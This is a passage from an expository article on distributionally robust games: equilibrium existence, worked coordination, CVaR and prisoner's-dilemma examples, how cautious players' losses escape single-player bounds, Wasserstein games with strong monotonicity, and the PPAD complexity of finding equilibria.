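A decision maker with both motives can use a separate parameter for each, for example by combining the CVaR mixture with a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The weight γ represents the taste for safety and stays fixed, while ε represents distrust and shrinks like 1/√K. In the earlier price example, A is worth 0.34 − 1.3ε. With ε = 0.6/√K, that is 0.262 at K = 100, about 0.332 at K = 10,000 and 0.34 in the limit. A contract guaranteed to pay 0.33 would beat A at K = 100 but lose to it at K = 10,000, so distrust is the only reason to prefer that contract. B's guaranteed 0.35 beats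 A at every sample size, and in the limit the taste for safety is the only remaining reason to prefer B.

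## When every player penalises uncertainty

In a game, other players may be cautious too, and each of them responds to what the rest do. A *distributionally robust equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which each player maximises a robust value given the others' strategies. In symbols, x* is an equilibrium if, for each player i and every strategy x_i that this player could use,

ρ_i(x_i*, x*_−i) ≥ ρ_i(x_i, x*_−i),

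where x*_−i stands for the strategies of everyone else. With all penalty weights at zero, this is a Nash equilibrium of the *empirical game*, whose payoff table contains the sample averages.

### From known payoffs to ambiguity sets

John Nash's theory of 1950 assumes that all players know the payoff table exactly. In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi allowed the payoffs to be random, with a distribution that everyone knows. In the 2006 model of Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas, players have no distribution and know only a set of possible payoff tables, so each maximises the lowest payoff over that set. Distributionally robust games lie between the last two models, because the players know a set of possible distributions.

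More than one group has claimed to be the first to propose such games. Qu and Goh published a version for risk-neutral players in 2012 and applied it to supply chains. Loizou (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*, let each player maximise the lowest CVaR over the ambiguity set, so players can differ in how much risk they tolerate, and presented the model as new. Bauso, Gao and Tembine (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Games*, also presented their model, which uses f-divergence balls, as new.

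The earlier theories are special cases of the model in *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (Loizou, 2016). Setting the CVaR level to 1 makes every player risk-neutral, and the ambiguity set then determines which game results. A set with one distribution gives Harsanyi's game. A set of all distributions with the same average payoff table gives Nash's game, because only the average matters to a risk-neutral player. A set that allows any average table within certain linear constraints gives Aghassi and Bertsimas's game.

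Gangwani and Sinha derive the ambiguity set from a coherent utility measure and the sampled payoff tables. Their players also know each other's measures, an important assumption that Loizou states explicitly.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Qu and three colleagues proved a general existence theorem in 2017, and Gangwani and Sinha give a shorter proof. Their proof, like many for Nash equilibrium, uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set. If the rule's graph is closed, some point belongs to the subset assigned to it.

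Here a point is a full strategy profile, and the rule assigns to it all the profiles in which each player best responds to the others. A point that belongs to its own subset is an equilibrium. Two properties of the robust value are enough to apply the theorem:

- Concavity in a player's own strategy. If two strategies are both best responses, any mixture of them is worth at least as much, so it is a best response too. The subsets are therefore convex.
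- Continuity in everyone's strategies. Each player then has at least one best response, and the graph is closed.

For any fixed distribution Q, a player's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities that the players assign to their actions, with the expected payoffs of the pure action profiles as coefficients. If these coefficients are bounded uniformly over Q in U, the player's lowest expected payoff over U is continuous in those probabilities. This condition always holds when U consists of reweightings of K finite payoff tables. It also holds for a Wasserstein ball if the payoffs are Lipschitz in the scenario.

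The proof uses concavity but not monotonicity. Equilibria therefore also exist when players subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, even if the multiple is too large for the resulting risk measure to be coherent. The proof fails for players who judge a strategy by a quantile of its payoffs, because quantiles are not concave in general.

Gangwani and Sinha also prove that these equilibria correspond to the Nash equilibria of a larger game, in which each player has its own adversary who picks a distribution from U to minimise that player's expected payoff. In equilibrium, each player maximises ordinary expected utility under its adversary's distribution. A distribution that is bad for one player may be good for another, so players who see the same data can act as if they held different beliefs.

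### Why mixing can beat every action

Gangwani and Sinha use a coordination game to illustrate the effect of mixing. Player 1 chooses up or down, player 2 chooses left or right, and both always receive the same payoff.

| | State 1, left | State 1, right | State 2, left | State 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the players guard against any probability of state 1 from 0.3 to 0.7, and player 2 plays left. Up then gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and down does the reverse, like the bets on red and blue in Ellsberg's urn with an unknown mix of colours. Each action has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.3, while a fair coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state.

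Replacing each entry of a game with its robust value and solving the resulting table by the usual methods can underestimate the robust value of a mixture, but never overestimate it. In this game, every entry would be 0.3, and so would the computed value of every mixture. A strategy profile's robust value is at least the average of the robust values of the action profiles it mixes, because the table assigns a separate worst case to each action profile, while the mixture faces a single one.

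As with the urn, the coin is a hedge only until it lands. A player whose toss selects "up" would prefer to toss again, so the equilibrium assumes that players follow the result of their own randomisation. In an ordinary game they have no reason to toss again, because every action in an equilibrium mixture has the same expected payoff as the mixture itself.

The same difficulty affects *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws an action profile at random and privately tells each player what to do. In an ordinary game, it is enough to check that no player gains by switching to another action, but here a player may still gain by switching to a mixture of actions. If the mediator chooses up-left or down-right with equal probability, a player told to play up knows that the other will play left. Up and down are then each worth 0.3 to that player, but an even mixture of them is worth 0.5,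 so the player should disobey. Gangwani and Sinha therefore let the mediator recommend mixed strategies and let players deviate to any other mixed strategy, which gives each player infinitely many options.

### A coordination game with a lopsided sample

Now suppose that state 1 occurs in 60 per cent of the sampled scenarios and that both players use mean-semideviation with weight γ. Let x be the probability of up, y the probability of left, and a = (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y). The expected payoff is ½ + a/2 in state 1 and ½ − a/2 in state 2. The mean is then ½ + 0.1a and the semideviation is 0.6 × 0.4 × |a|, which gives

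ρ = ½ + 0.1a − 0.24γ|a|.

At up-left, a = 1, and each player has a mean of 0.6 and a robust value of 0.6 − 0.24γ. If player 1 moves towards an even mixture, a falls towards zero, and each unit of that fall lowers the mean by 0.1 and the penalty by 0.24γ. Up-left therefore remains an equilibrium as long as γ is below 0.1/0.24 (about 0.417). The same holds for down-right.

When γ exceeds 0.417, both of these equilibria disappear. The remaining equilibria are all the profiles in which at least one player mixes evenly, and each yields exactly 0.5. The ambiguity set for mean-semideviation contains probabilities of state 1 between 0.6 − 0.24γ and 0.6 + 0.24γ. The players agree that state 1 is the better bet until this range includes one half, at γ ≈ 0.417, and then they hedge.

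A heavier penalty makes the equilibria less sensitive to the data. At γ = 0, the equilibria are up-left and down-right if slightly more than half of the sampled scenarios are in state 1, but up-right and down-left if slightly less than half are. At γ = 0.8, no pure equilibrium exists when the share in state 1 is between about 0.325 and 0.675, so moderate sampling errors leave the set of equilibria unchanged. At γ = 0.2, this range narrows to between about 0.45 and 0.55.

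If the true probability is 0.45, the even mixture beats up-left by 0.05. If it is 0.6, the even mixture gives each player 0.1 less than up-left, and more data will not make up the difference while γ stays fixed. *Asymptotic Convergence Analysis for Distributional Robust Optimization and Equilibrium Problems* (Sun and Xu, 2013) proves that, under moderate conditions, robust equilibria computed from samples converge to their true counterparts as the samples grow. But the true counterparts are still robust equilibria, and their ambiguity sets need not shrink to a single distribution. With γ = 0.5 and a true probability of 0.6, the players still hedge between the two states even when they know the odds.

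If the players meet only once, a taste for safety does not justify the even mixture either. Each player receives either 1 or nothing, and the probability of receiving 1 is 0.5 with the even mixture and 0.6 with up-left, so anyone who prefers more to less would choose up-left. The semideviation does not reflect this, because it measures how payoffs vary between states after averaging over the players' own randomisation. It describes a taste for safety better when one state persists over many rounds, because the randomisation then averages out and an even mixture delivers about 0.5 per round.

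### The loss bound stops at one player

The comparison inequality covers the case where one player switches to penalising uncertainty and the others keep their strategies fixed. When every player switches, each player's opponents may change their strategies too.

Let s be an equilibrium of the empirical game, b player i's robust best response to it, and x* the new robust equilibrium. Player i's total loss has two parts:

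V_i(s) − V_i(x*) = [V_i(s) − V_i(b, s_−i)] + [V_i(b, s_−i) − V_i(x*)].

The comparison inequality bounds the first bracket by γR. It does not bound the second bracket, which is the effect of the other players' reaction, together with player i's response to it.

In the coordination game with γ = 0.5, the whole loss falls in the first bracket. Player 1 loses 0.1 by switching from *up* to an even mixture, which is within the bound of 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12. Player 2's reaction then makes no difference, because an even mixture yields 0.5 against any strategy.

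Even here the bound does not cover every change of equilibrium. At γ = 0.2, up-left and the profile in which both players mix evenly are both equilibria. If the players end up at the second instead of the first, each loses 0.1, which exceeds the bound of 0.048. Caution does not cause this loss, since both equilibria also exist at γ = 0, but a player who relies on the bound to predict the outcome of the game would still be wrong.

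The second bracket can be arbitrarily large. Suppose player 1 chooses between options A and B from the five-scenario table, and player 2 chooses to be gentle or harsh. If player 2 is harsh, player 1 loses M under either option. Player 2 earns 1 by being gentle towards A or harsh towards B, and nothing otherwise. With mean-semideviation, player 1 prefers A when γ is below 0.417 and B when it is above, whatever player 2 does. As γ rises past this threshold, the equilibrium moves from A and gentle to B and harsh. Player 1's average payoff drops from 0.40 to 0.35 − M, but the bound at γ = 0.5 is 0.06 however large M is.

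### When the other player adjusts

The CVaR game that Gangwani and Sinha take from Peng, Zhang and Zhu (2020) is less contrived. The only uncertain payoff is player 1's when both players choose their first action. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2, first action | Player 2, second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, risky action | 0 or 2 with equal odds; 3 | 0; 2 |
| Player 1, steady action | 2; 0 | −1; 1 |

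Let y be the probability that player 2 plays the first action. Player 1's expected payoff from the risky action is then 0 in the bad state and 2y in the good state, with a mean of y. The expected payoff from the steady action is 2y − (1 − y) = 3y − 1 in both states.

Player 1 uses the mixture of mean and CVaR with α below 0.5. With two equally likely states, CVaR is then the payoff in the bad state. The risky action is worth (1 − γ)y and the steady one 3y − 1. A mixture of the two actions is worth the weighted average of their values, because the same state is the worst for both.

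No pair of pure strategies is stable. If player 1 always takes the risky action, player 2 prefers the first action, against which the steady action is better. If player 1 always takes the steady action, player 2 prefers the second, against which the risky action is better. Player 1 is willing to mix only if the two actions have equal robust values:

(1 − γ)y = 3y − 1, so y = 1/(2 + γ).

Player 2 is willing to mix only if player 1 plays each action half the time, which makes both of player 2's actions worth 1.5. Player 1's mean payoff in equilibrium is therefore

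½y + ½(3y − 1) = 2y − ½.

Gangwani and Sinha solve for this equilibrium but do not compare the fall in mean payoff with the one-player bound. At γ = 0, y is one half and player 1's mean payoff is 0.5. For a positive γ, the mean payoff falls by 1 − 2y = γ/(2 + γ). In the original equilibrium, player 1 receives 0.25 in the bad state and 0.75 in the good one, so the penalty R is 0.25 and the bound is γ/4. The fall exceeds the bound at every positive γ.

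If only player 1 became cautious and player 2 still mixed evenly, the loss would be zero, because both of player 1's actions would average 0.5 and player 1 would move to the steady one. The entire fall therefore comes from the second bracket.

| γ | Player 2's first action (y) | Player 1's payoff, bad state | Player 1's payoff, good state | Mean | Fall in mean | Bound, γ/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
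| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The fall is 4/(2 + γ) times the bound, so it is almost twice the bound when γ is small. Choosing a milder measure does not bring the fall within the bound. When α is at least 0.5, the ratio of the fall to the bound is 4/(2 + γ(1 − α)/α), which also lies between 4/3 and 2.

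Caution makes player 1 worse off in both states, even though player 1's strategy never changes. Player 2's strategy changes because a cautious player 1 would otherwise abandon the risky action. Equilibrium returns only when player 2 plays the second action often enough to make the steady action unattractive. Gangwani and Sinha emphasise that the variance of player 1's payoff falls steadily as γ rises, but this happens only because the payoff falls faster in the good state than in the bad one.

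They also point out that CVaR gives player 1 a payoff threshold with a guaranteed probability. For α below 0.5 this threshold is the bad-state payoff, which falls from 0.25 to 0 as γ rises from 0 to 1. This payoff is an average over both players' randomisation, so player 1 can still get −1 in a single play, by taking the steady action when player 2 takes the second action. The probability of this rises from 25 to 33 per cent over the same range of γ.

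These results hold only if player 2 knows γ. If player 2 believes that player 1 is indifferent to risk and keeps mixing evenly, player 1 can be as cautious as they like without losing expected utility, so a cautious player in this game has a reason to hide their caution.

### Caution and cooperation

Equilibrium effects can also be favourable. Gangwani and Sinha use a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each is tempted to defect, although both would do better if they both cooperated. The true distribution in this variant has three scenarios.

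| Scenario | Probability | Both cooperate | One defects (cooperator, defector) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dilemma | 1/2 | 3 each | 0, 5 | 1 each |
| Only cooperation pays | 1/4 | 3 each | 0, 0 | 0 each |
| Only joint defection pays | 1/4 | 0 each | 0, 0 | 1 each |
| Average | | 2.25 each | 0, 2.5 | 0.75 each |

In terms of average payoffs, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 2.5 instead of 2.25 against a cooperator, and 0.75 instead of 0 against a defector.

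In each of 100 trials, they drew five scenarios, computed a mean-semideviation equilibrium from them, and tested its strategies on 10,000 fresh draws. As γ increased, average payoffs on the fresh draws rose, though not steadily, and the worst-case payoff fell. They compare the improvement to the one that variance penalties give a single decision maker with little data. They also note that a game can have several equilibria, so they cannot claim that payoffs rise with γ in general.

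Their payoff tables suggest another cause, unrelated to small samples. Against a cooperator, defecting pays 5 half the time and otherwise nothing, while cooperating pays 3 three-quarters of the time and otherwise nothing. The semideviations are 1.25 and 0.56, so the penalty is larger for defecting. Even if the players know the true distribution exactly, once γ exceeds about 0.50 they have an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 0.78 and both average about 1.84. Mutual defection, at 0.75 each, remains an equilibrium for every γ up to 1.

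A penalty can therefore more than double both players' average payoffs even with unlimited data, provided they reach the cooperative equilibrium. This effect may account for at least some of the experimental gain. One could distinguish it from a correction for sampling error by repeating the experiment with thousands of scenarios instead of five. If the gain persisted, small samples could not be the explanation. The result would also depend on which equilibrium the solver found.

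### Doubts about opponents

A player may know the payoffs but not what the other players will do. *Strategically robust game theory via optimal transport* (Lanzetti and four colleagues, 2025) proposes an equilibrium concept for this case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2025) describes the concept as using optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, to protect players against uncertainty in their opponents' behaviour.

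Guarding against error in the opponent's probabilities can instead raise a player's expected utility. In the CVaR game, let player 1 maximise expected utility but guard against player 2's probability y being up to 0.1 away from its equilibrium value. (This is a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 if the distance between player 2's two actions is 1.) Both of player 1's actions have higher expected utility when y is higher, so the worst case is y − 0.1. Player 1 mixes only if the two actions are equally good in that case, which means y − 0.1 = 0.5, or y = 0.6. Player 1's expected utility is then 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 without this caution and 0.3 under the CVaR penalty with γ = 0.5.

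The two kinds of caution shift player 2's strategy in opposite directions because they discourage different actions. Uncertainty about payoffs discourages the risky action, so player 2 must shift towards the second action to make the risky and steady actions equally attractive again. Uncertainty about player 2 mainly discourages the steady action, whose payoff is three times as sensitive to y, so player 2 must shift towards the first action.

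In the coordination game, doubts about what the opponent will play hardly matter. If state 1 has a known probability of 0.6 and player 2 is supposed to play left, player 1's best choice is still up even if player 2 might play right as much as half the time. But a penalty on payoff uncertainty with γ = 0.5 is enough to eliminate the (up, left) equilibrium. Calling a strategy profile robust is therefore not meaningful without saying what the players are uncertain about.

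### Wasserstein games and a bound that survives

Most recent work on Wasserstein games keeps the ambiguity in the payoffs and focuses on players who choose quantities rather than mix over a short list of actions. Wang and colleagues give each player a private data set, so players can differ in their empirical distributions as well as their attitudes to ambiguity. Each player considers every distribution, rather than only those within a fixed radius, and penalises each one by λ times its transport distance from that player's data. A lower λ means more caution. Players need not share their data or their ambiguity sets.

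Their main condition is *strong monotonicity*. Roughly, each player's payoff must curve downwards in that player's own decision by enough to outweigh the interactions between players. If the original game has this property with constant μ in every scenario, the robust game keeps it as long as

μ > √n · max_i L_x,i L_ξ,i / (2λ_i),

where n is the number of players. L_x,i measures how strongly the scenario affects player i's marginal payoff, and L_ξ,i how strongly the players' decisions affect the payoff's sensitivity to the scenario. The right-hand side grows as players become more cautious, so too much caution can destroy the property even in a well-behaved game.

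A strongly monotone game has at most one equilibrium, so there can be no jumps from one to another. Wang and colleagues use this property to design an algorithm whose average squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, up to an error that the user chooses in advance. They test it on a market in which competing firms decide how much to produce.

The same property yields what the comparison inequality could not, a bound that allows everyone to adjust. Let F(x) list every player's marginal payoff with the sign reversed, and let γG(x) be the change that the players' penalties make to it, where G has length at most L. Let s be the equilibrium without penalties and x* the equilibrium with them. Since no player can gain at either point,

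F(s)·(x* − s) ≥ 0 and (F(x*) + γG(x*))·(s − x*) ≥ 0.

Adding the two and applying strong monotonicity gives μ‖x* − s‖² ≤ γL‖x* − s‖, so the equilibrium moves by at most γL/μ. If a player's expected utility changes by at most ℓ per unit of movement in the whole profile, that player loses at most ℓγL/μ. This bound is proportional to γ, whereas a single decision maker with similar curvature loses only in proportion to γ². The difference arises because, at an equilibrium, a player's utility has zero slope in that player's own decision but usually not in the other players' decisions.

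Games with mixed strategies lack this curvature, so μ is zero and the bound is infinite. This is why a small penalty can have a large effect in the examples with two actions per player.

### Finding an equilibrium

Gangwani and Sinha show that finding an approximate equilibrium, one in which no player can gain more than a small ε by switching, is *PPAD-complete* in general. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. It includes the corresponding problem for ordinary games, and no known algorithm solves its hardest problems in polynomial time. The hardness is unsurprising because every ordinary game is a robust game whose ambiguity set has one member, and Gangwani and Sinha call the result somewhat contrived. For games with a positive penalty based on semideviation, absolute deviation or CVaR, they prove only that the problem belongs to PPAD.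 These games are therefore no harder than ordinary ones in this sense, but they might be easier. A later version of the paper adds an approximation scheme that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

Some standard methods for finding equilibria no longer work. Support enumeration tries different guesses about which actions each player uses and solves for the probabilities that make their payoffs equal, but here an action in the mixture can be worth less than the mixture. The Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games needs conditions that are linear in the unknowns, but the conditions for a robust equilibrium contain products of the two players' probabilities. General-purpose solvers can handle such conditions in small games, but they failed as the games grew in Gangwani and Sinha's tests, which went up to 50 actions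 per player and 500 scenarios. Gradient methods did better, but in a harder test with 50 actions and between 500 and 4,000 scenarios, they found a strategy profile with a verified gain from switching of at most 0.01 in fewer than half of the games.
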